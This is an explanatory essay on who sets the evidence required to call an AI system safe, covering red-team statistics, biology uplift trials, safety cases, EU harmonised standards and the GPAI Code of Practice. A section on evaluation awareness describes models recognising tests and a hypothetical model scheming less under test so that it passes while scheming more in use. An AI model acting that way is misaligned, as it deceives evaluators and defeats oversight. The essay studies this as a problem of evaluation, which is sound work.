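# Who Decides What Evidence Is Enough to Call an AI System Safe

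## What an evidentiary bar consists of

An evidentiary bar is the rule or judgement that settles what evidence a developer needs to support a claim that an AI system is safe, and whether the developer has supplied it. Drug regulators and nuclear inspectors have worked with such bars for decades. The bars for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) are recent, and a scattered group of bodies sets them: European standards committees, lawmakers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, the companies that build the models, and the outside reviewers they engage. A bar can change because researchers have learned something new. It can also change without new findings, because a new government takes office or the existing one changes its mind. This second kind of change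 is political redefinition, and how easily it can happen depends on what the bar consists of and who controls it.

### One claim and five parts

AI developers make claims close to "this model does not give serious help in making a biological weapon" in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Sonnet 5 would give only "limited" help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, and noted some uncertainty. Whether a claim like this stands depends on exactly what it asserts, which evidence counts, how much of it the developer must produce, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and who decides.

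Whether a safety claim is true can depend on its wording alone. For a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assumed an ability to help with known weapons but judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, which it called "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. So the claim that Mythos 5 gives "no serious help" is false if it covers known weapons, but arguably true if it covers only novel ones. It also matters whether the claim is about the model or the product people use. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 flags a biology request, Anthropic sends the request to a different model with less biological ability, so a claim could be true of the product but false of the model alone.

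An evidentiary bar also specifies what kinds of evidence count. These may include capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), red-teaming by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, data on incidents in real use, records of the procedure the developer followed, and argument that connects the evidence. Different kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, four (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.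 *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when novices solved biology problems at a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, these results would reassure an official who admits only laboratory trials, but not one who admits computer-based tests.

The laboratory trial also shows how much turns on the burden of proof, the rule that says who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the critics must prove danger. The difference in completion rates was nowhere near statistical significance, so the AI models pass. Now suppose the developer must prove that AI does not so much as double a novice's chances. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success at a typical task, with a 95% interval running from 0.74 to 2.62. A doubling sits inside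 that interval, so on the same data the models fail. (People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which is hard to square with "no help".)

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts this burden on developers, both at deployment and for as long as the system runs. Companies have sometimes taken it on themselves. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as "High capability" in biology and turned on the matching safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model under stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. Both decisions were cautious, but each company had set its own threshold and judged the evidence against it, so it remains free to be less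 cautious in the future.

### What a clean test is worth

The amount of evidence is the one part of a bar that lends itself to calculation. Suppose testers put 300 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same shortcut for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the "rule of 3".

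A 1% upper bound on the failure rate might be acceptable for rudeness, but for help with weapons it would allow 10,000 failures in a million requests. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, testers need 299 trials without a failure to establish a bound of 1%, and 29,956 to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review had 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would get through a suite of that size without a failure 81% of the time.

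These figures are optimistic because they assume independent trials. Testers often write a few templates and then paraphrase them. If 300 prompts are 12 families of 25 paraphrases, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction divides the count by 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 88 independent trials. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but counting correlated paraphrases as independent trials certainly overstates the evidence.

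Trials help only if they resemble real use. A clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of request the testers sent. Someone who splits a request into innocent-looking steps, or asks in another language, is sending a different kind of request, and the bound does not apply to it without some further reason to think the two kinds are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. For a claim about weapons, the relevant comparison is with what real attackers type, and nobody seems to have a large public collection of that.

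The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for this. In one case, Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The paper also gives an example with invented figures, in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the permitted limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by twenty percentage points, the model passes even though its rate in use is 25%.

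It is unsettled how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour in practice. *SayDo* (2026), which studied models controlling simulated robots, found that one open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but found no sign that the suspicion systematically drove the outcomes. The studies surveyed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) disagree. Some report that awareness of a test shifts behaviour, while one reports that adding or removing thoughts about being tested has at most small effects on the answers. This doubt is enough to weaken a clean result, and running more copies of the same recognisable test would not remove it.

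Skilled attacks yield more evidence for the effort than bulk testing. If a red team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign raises the odds that a model is acceptable ninefold. Where the feared failure rate is 1 in 1,000, Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that. Crediting a failed campaign with that much evidence requires knowing both success rates. Measuring the 90% means running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients, and for how long.

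### Process, outcome and the safety case

The answers to those questions are evidence of process. They show whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, hired qualified experts, wrote up the results and had the right committee sign them. Evidence of outcome bears on whether the system is safe. A developer can follow every step of a procedure and still release a dangerous model if the procedure was poor or the danger was new. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes a set of requirements for trustworthy evidence but says that meeting them all would not settle whether the system is safe. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) describes the corresponding mistake of treating the existence of a result as sufficient evidence of safety.

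Process evidence appeals to anyone who has to enforce a bar, because an inspector can check it without being able to judge the science. It is also useful for supporting outcome evidence. A red team's failure means little until someone shows that the team was competent and wanted to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about negative evidence in general.

A safety case is an attempt to organize all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AISI takes its wording from a British defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in such industries update the document from the start of development until they retire the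 system.

A checklist has the same items for every system, and a developer completes it by ticking them. In a safety case for the weapons claim, by contrast, the developer would have to explain why the system is safe (for example, the model lacks the knowledge, or the filters stop anyone from getting at it), why the tests support that explanation, and why anyone should trust the tests. A reviewer can challenge any step in this argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that reviewers weigh the relevance and strength of each piece of evidence and verify a selection of the evidence themselves.

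It also warned that researchers understood far less about how to support safety arguments that don't rely on a model being incapable of causing the harm. In 2024 AISI could still write that existing models lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were enough. The warning has become more pressing because that argument is becoming harder to make in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High capability for biological and chemical risk, so the safety claim there depends on safeguards.

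The checklist makes political redefinition easier to spot, because weakening it means deleting an item, which others can see. The standard for a safety case depends partly on what its reader finds compelling, so a new reader who is easier to convince can lower it without changing the rules.

### Why the bar contains a value judgement

With better statistics, a regulator could work out how many trials bring the bound to 1 in 10,000, but would still have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough. Richard Rudner gave the classic explanation in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we can be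 less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when the evidence falls short of proof.

Under Kaur's formula, the number of trials required depends on how bad the regulator considers each kind of error. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts out thinking danger and safety equally likely. This regulator needs 92,097 failure-free trials to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate half as high. A successor who considers the release only ten times as bad needs 46,049, about half as many, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

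Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that such judgements enter well before the final verdict. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of experts re-examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look less dangerous and can lead to regulation that is too weak, while calling them cancerous can make regulation stricter than necessary. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Testers of AI models face the same choice when they decide whether a vague or half-wrong answer about a pathogen counts as harmful.

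In the main reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, and one can't tell from the hypothesis "this batch is free of live virus" which use is intended. On this view, AI testers would report only the probability that the model gives serious help with a weapon.

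Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Douglas agrees, and adds that reporting a probability only makes the value judgement harder to see. Rudner's argument seems logically hasty, since a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a theory about that degree. The practical objection is stronger, because an estimate for a rare catastrophe depends on dozens of choices about what to test and what to count, and few officials could redo those choices themselves. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but holds that scientists who advise policy makers cannot in practice avoid value judgements.

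Rudner's and Jeffrey's views have similar implications for who sets the bar. Someone weighs one kind of error against the other, whether it is the testers, as Rudner argues, or the person who acts on their numbers, as Jeffrey argues. When the public would bear both the harm of a bad release and the lost benefits of a needless delay, elected officials have a legitimate part in that judgment, so a new government does not corrupt the science merely by moving the bar.

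According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Douglas lets values help decide what counts as a sufficient reason but does not let them replace or cancel evidence. A minister may say that 1 in 10,000 is too strict, but may not throw out a kind of test because its results are unwelcome. The same entry raises doubts about whether anyone can reliably enforce this limit and prevent abuse, because a method chosen out of caution can look identical from outside to one chosen to get the desired answer. It also credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the idea that a profession commits itself to standards of inference in advance, so that individual scientists do not adjust them case by case. This suggests a partial remedy, because it is harder to bend a standard towards a result that nobody has seen yet.

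Motives are hard to prove. The manner of a change leaves a record, and five questions cover most of it:

1. **Who can change the bar?** It might be a legislature, a committee, one official or the developer itself.
2. **By what act?** Amending a statute takes a majority; revising a company policy may take only a new version of a document.
3. **How fast?** A slow procedure gives opponents time to organise, and it also delays changes that new findings justify.
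4. **With what notice and reasons?** If the body must publish its reasons, outsiders can check whether they cite new evidence or only new priorities.
5. **Subject to what review?** A court, an auditor or a parliament may be able to reverse the change, or nobody may.

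## European harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes some uses of AI as "high-risk". Many involve decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a place at university. In others, AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or a lift. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer (the "provider") must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. General-purpose models fall under separate rules and a voluntary Code of Practice, so the high-risk requirements apply to a frontier model only when someone builds it into a system for one of these uses.

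The Act's requirements are broad. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must give it "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not specify the level, how to measure it or how many applicants to test the software on. The EU relies on harmonised standards for these details, which private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. No parliament votes on these standards, although they determine much of the evidence required for high-risk AI.

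### How a legal duty becomes a test

The process starts with a standardisation request from the European Commission. The current one, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced a 2023 request and covers ten areas, from risk management and datasets to conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the law. The Commission sent it to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, which were free to refuse it. Under the request, standards must contain objectively verifiable criteria and testing methods "where applicable", must not contradict the AI Act's definitions, and must include an annex that matches their clauses to the Act's requirements.

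The drafters may build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies already use, was an obvious candidate for quality management. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had ruled this standard out because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas in the Act it is the probability and severity of harm to anyone.

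JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been drafting the standards since 2021. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment. In the ordinary procedure, the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text, after which CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

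A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first uses a checklist to assess the standard against the Act and the request, and cites it if satisfied. For example, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried this assessment on all the drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the requirements were.

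Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a provider who follows the standard as meeting the requirements it covers until someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". Without a cited standard, the company with the ranking software has to persuade an authority that its own tests were good enough, and inconclusive evidence counts against it. If there is a cited standard, the company has to show that it followed it, and the authority then bears the risk of inconclusive evidence.

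Providers may prove compliance without using the standards. This option is least attractive to makers of biometric systems such as face recognition, who may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them. For most other uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards.

So far, one AI standard is known to have completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. EN 18286 therefore carries the presumption of conformity, although the duties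 it supports do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In July, the other standards, on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment, were still drafts, according to the Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

### Who sits on JTC 21, and who can afford to

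Experts join the committee through their national standards body. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides that the committee's secretariat prepared for national officials describe participants from more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. The slides give no breakdown by type of participant, and the public can't work one out because the committee's online platform identifies each expert only by the national body that appointed them.

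The balance of interests on the committee is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, argues that a few large technology companies dominate. The Commission has no official statistics, but points to a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right, because a headcount does not measure who writes the text or attends every meeting, and "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. The Observatory wants consultants to declare those clients, which would settle the second point.

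Drafting takes years of meetings, and some participants can afford to attend much more easily than others. A large company can pay an engineer to attend as part of the job. The EU funds four organisations to represent other interests. According to the European Commission, they receive yearly averages of €1.65 million for small businesses (SBS), €1.37 million for consumers (ANEC), €833,000 for the environment (ECOS) and €366,000 for trade unions (ETUC). Those sums cover all European standardisation, including AI. A separate programme, StandICT, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 individual experts in information technology standards, or roughly €8,000 each. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the four organisations' main difficulties.

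They still have considerable influence. SBS chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group and ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS seems mostly to observe.

The Commission defends a central role for industry by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected the Observatory's suggestion to adopt the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. Although this is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, it is a weak reason not to publish them. The Commission's only comment on publishing them was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

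### What the standards ask a provider to show

EN 18286 applies to the organisation that makes the AI system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. In its request, the Commission required the drafters to cover everything in Article 17 of the Act. Under that article, a provider needs a written strategy for complying with the law; procedures for designing the system and checking the design; procedures for testing it before, during and after development, with a stated frequency; arrangements for managing data and risks; a plan for monitoring the system once it is on sale; a way of reporting serious incidents; and a scheme setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

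For the ranking software, an assessor could check that the company has a test procedure, ran it on schedule, kept the results and acted on failures. This process evidence would reveal a company that never tested its product, but not one that diligently tested for the wrong thing. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard turns legal requirements into processes that others can verify, and so gives consumers stronger safeguards. It does seem to make the processes verifiable, but whether consumers get stronger safeguards depends heavily on standards that do not exist yet, because a quality management system is only as good as the technical tests the company runs inside it.

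A quality management standard is also in some tension with the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company. Such a standard can hardly avoid being about the company. The request explicitly asked for one, so its citation is not an anomaly, but the first presumption of conformity available under the AI Act's standards concerns how a provider works rather than how its system performs.

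The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with the system's safety. It has to cover Article 9 of the Act, which requires a provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, test the system and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The resulting file would list the hazards and record an estimate for each, the measures taken, the test results and a judgement about the remaining risk.

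Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider makes the judgement first. The provider also chooses the "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that tests must use, to suit the system's purpose. Neither the Act nor the Commission's request requires prEN 18228 to set a level of acceptable risk. A single number would make little sense for a standard that covers exam marking, border control and credit scoring, but the request also allows specifications for particular sectors, where a number would be more feasible.

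The request's strongest demands for evidence of outcomes concern accuracy. Standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels, and should include ways of measuring accuracy against suitable levels for certain kinds of system "where justified". But the provider still chooses the metrics and levels. Suppose the ranking company declares that its software will wrongly reject fewer than 1% of fully qualified applicants. By the rule of 3, it can support this claim by testing the software on about 300 such applicants with no wrongful rejections. If it declares 5% instead, it needs only about 60, again with no wrongful rejections. Declaring the threshold before the test is a safeguard, but nothing in this arrangement stops the company from choosing one that is easy to meet.

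A market surveillance authority can still argue that the threshold was too lenient, but if a cited standard lets the provider choose the threshold, the authority has to argue against a presumption of conformity.

### The decision to skip a vote

The standards are very late. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and reported significant delays in September 2024. The second request, from June 2025, set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, but in slides from September 2025 the committee gave the deadline as August 2026. It attributed the delay to technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

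In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the committees, asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. In that case the committee would address any comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

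Members left out of the small group had grounds to object. Being "already active" depends partly on who can pay for the time, so the rule favours the participants whose dominance the critics were complaining about. The way comments are handled is a more serious problem. If a consumer group points out in the enquiry that a test is too weak, and the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the weak test goes into the published standard. If the Commission then cites that version, providers who meet the weak test are presumed to conform until a corrected edition replaces it.

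CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. They could reasonably have added that a second vote on an unchanged text would achieve little, because a draft passes the enquiry only with enough support from the national bodies. But the shortcut also removes the round of corrections between the enquiry and the second vote. The Commission's assessment then becomes the last chance to stop a faulty standard, and the Commission can refuse to cite the standard but can't rewrite it.

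### Two court rulings and an Ombudsman's inquiry

Europeans have long worried about private bodies writing rules with legal effect, and the EU's Court of Justice has addressed the issue twice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of stone that contained pyrite and swelled beneath the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It justified this partly by the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, including what it called "detailed monitoring".

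In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that CEN sells, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because they form part of the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend this reasoning from finished standards to the drafting process. It asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the JTC 21 working group that handles risk and quality management, and the affiliations of the experts. The Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed affiliations. Five of its officials have logins to the committee's platform, but the platform does not show affiliations. In July 2025 the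 Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with a letter that recorded the Observatory's concerns about secrecy and the influence of big technology companies.

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. It argued that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts and minutes, and that the Commission must withhold any it holds because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked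 for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them. She still made a series of suggestions for greater transparency, which her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later.

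The Commission can fairly call this a vindication, but it rests on only two events, the trial review of February 2025 and the one citation of October 2026. The suggestions are not binding. For now, outsiders can comment on a draft during the enquiry and read the standard after it has become law, but they can't find out who argued for a weaker test or who employs that person.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

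The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have begun. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight for the listed uses are unchanged.

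The legislators cited late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. They wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Act never made the duties conditional on standards, so a careful provider could have worked directly from its text. But that provider would have had to prove compliance without knowing much about what an authority would accept, and biometric providers would have needed outside assessors while the assessment system was also running late.

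The length of the first postponement also looks defensible. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the accelerated standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286. At that pace, the remaining citations would come in spring 2027, leaving providers about eight months to adapt before December. There is also a reason for the later date for products. The Omnibus calls for further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, and nobody can finish these until the basic ones exist.

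Late standards don't explain every change in the Omnibus, however. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component" so that it depends on the purpose the provider assigns to the system. It let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that the Act had reserved for the very smallest, so many providers won't have to meet the full Article 17 duty. It also let the Commission limit some AI Act requirements for products where another EU law already gives equivalent protection. Each change may be sensible, but no new finding about the safety of AI systems prompted them. They are decisions about how much burden is worth bearing, which makes them political redefinition by the definition used here, though elected legislators made them openly.

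The episode also gives participants who want another postponement an incentive to delay the standards. Companies that will have to meet the duties help write the standards, and the duties were postponed when the standards were late. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the committee's explanations for the delay are believable.

Under the Commission's draft of November 2025, the duties would have started a set period after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, chose fixed dates instead. The Commission therefore does not decide when the duties start, and any further delay needs another law.

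### How the Commission could set the bar itself

A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a harmonised standard by lodging a formal objection under Regulation 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation. Consumer groups and trade unions can't lodge one. The objector has to explain why the standard falls short of the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. This is a useful check on CEN and CENELEC but a weaker one on the Commission, which judges objections to standards it has already approved.

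Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission a more powerful tool, "common specifications", which are technical requirements that the Commission writes itself. Meeting them creates the same presumption of conformity as meeting a cited standard. Under the version adopted in 2024, the Commission may use this tool only if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and a committee of national officials votes on the text.

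The case for this power is obvious from the last three years. If private bodies can delay a law by failing to write a standard, somebody accountable to the public should be able to step in. The power also gives CEN and CENELEC a reason to work faster.

It also allows political change, because the decision to use it is largely left to the Commission's judgement. The standards bodies have already missed the deadline in most of the ten areas, and whether a citation is likely "within a reasonable period" depends largely on the Commission, which does the citing. A future Commission that thought the Act was holding back European companies could find the draft on accuracy inadequate, decline to cite it, and write a specification that lets providers use any metric they like. A Commission with the opposite outlook could require a minimum number of test cases and an outside tester. Neither would need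 new evidence about AI systems or have to hold a public enquiry like the one a standard goes through.

A common specification can't override the Act, the national officials can block it, and the Court of Justice can annul it. The Commission must repeal a specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. Where a cited standard already exists, as for quality management, the Commission would have to withdraw the citation before adopting a specification. A stricter specification would be harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider who does so has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

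The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, which includes provisions on common specifications and new transparency requirements. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomes the proposal.

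### The five questions for the European standards

1. **Who can change the bar?** Parliament and the Council control the legal requirements and the dates. CEN and CENELEC control the text of the standards. The Commission controls which standards count, and can write its own specifications if the conditions of Article 41 hold.
2. **By what act?** Changing the requirements or dates takes an amending regulation. Changing a test takes a new edition of the standard and a Commission decision to cite it, or else a common specification. Withdrawing a citation takes a Commission decision alone.
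3. **How fast?** The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to citation. Nobody has yet used Article 41 for high-risk AI, but it would probably be faster than drafting a standard.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** Legislators publish their reasons, and draft standards go through a public enquiry. The committee's minutes and the experts' employers stay hidden, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test changed because of new evidence or because of who was in the room.
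5. **Subject to what review?** The Court of Justice can interpret cited standards and annul Commission decisions. Member states and Parliament can lodge formal objections, which the Commission decides. The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission but can't force it, or CEN and CENELEC, to change anything.

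## Laws that hold frontier developers to frameworks they write themselves

The EU and three American states require developers of frontier models to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and follow it. This differs from the approach to high-risk AI, which uses harmonised standards. The framework describes which abilities the developer would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does if it finds them. The developer therefore sets many of the evidence requirements that its own model has to meet.

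### What the EU Code asks for

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew over 1,600 written submissions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed the experts.

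The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with the model only if it is. The Code does not fix the tiers, so one company could set its limit at doubling a novice's chances of making a known virus and another at a tenfold increase, since both are measurable.

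The developer must also leave a safety margin, in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, could not rule out that AI doubled their success at a typical task. A developer that had set its limit at a doubling would have to explain how its margin covered that possibility. This moves some of the burden of proof onto the developer, but the developer chooses the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

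The Code is stricter about the quality of testing. Evaluations must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios, and must minimise the chance that the model deceives them. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of good work. It doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

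Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. New flagship models will rarely qualify, because they are built to score higher. The exception is fairly generous to smaller models, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

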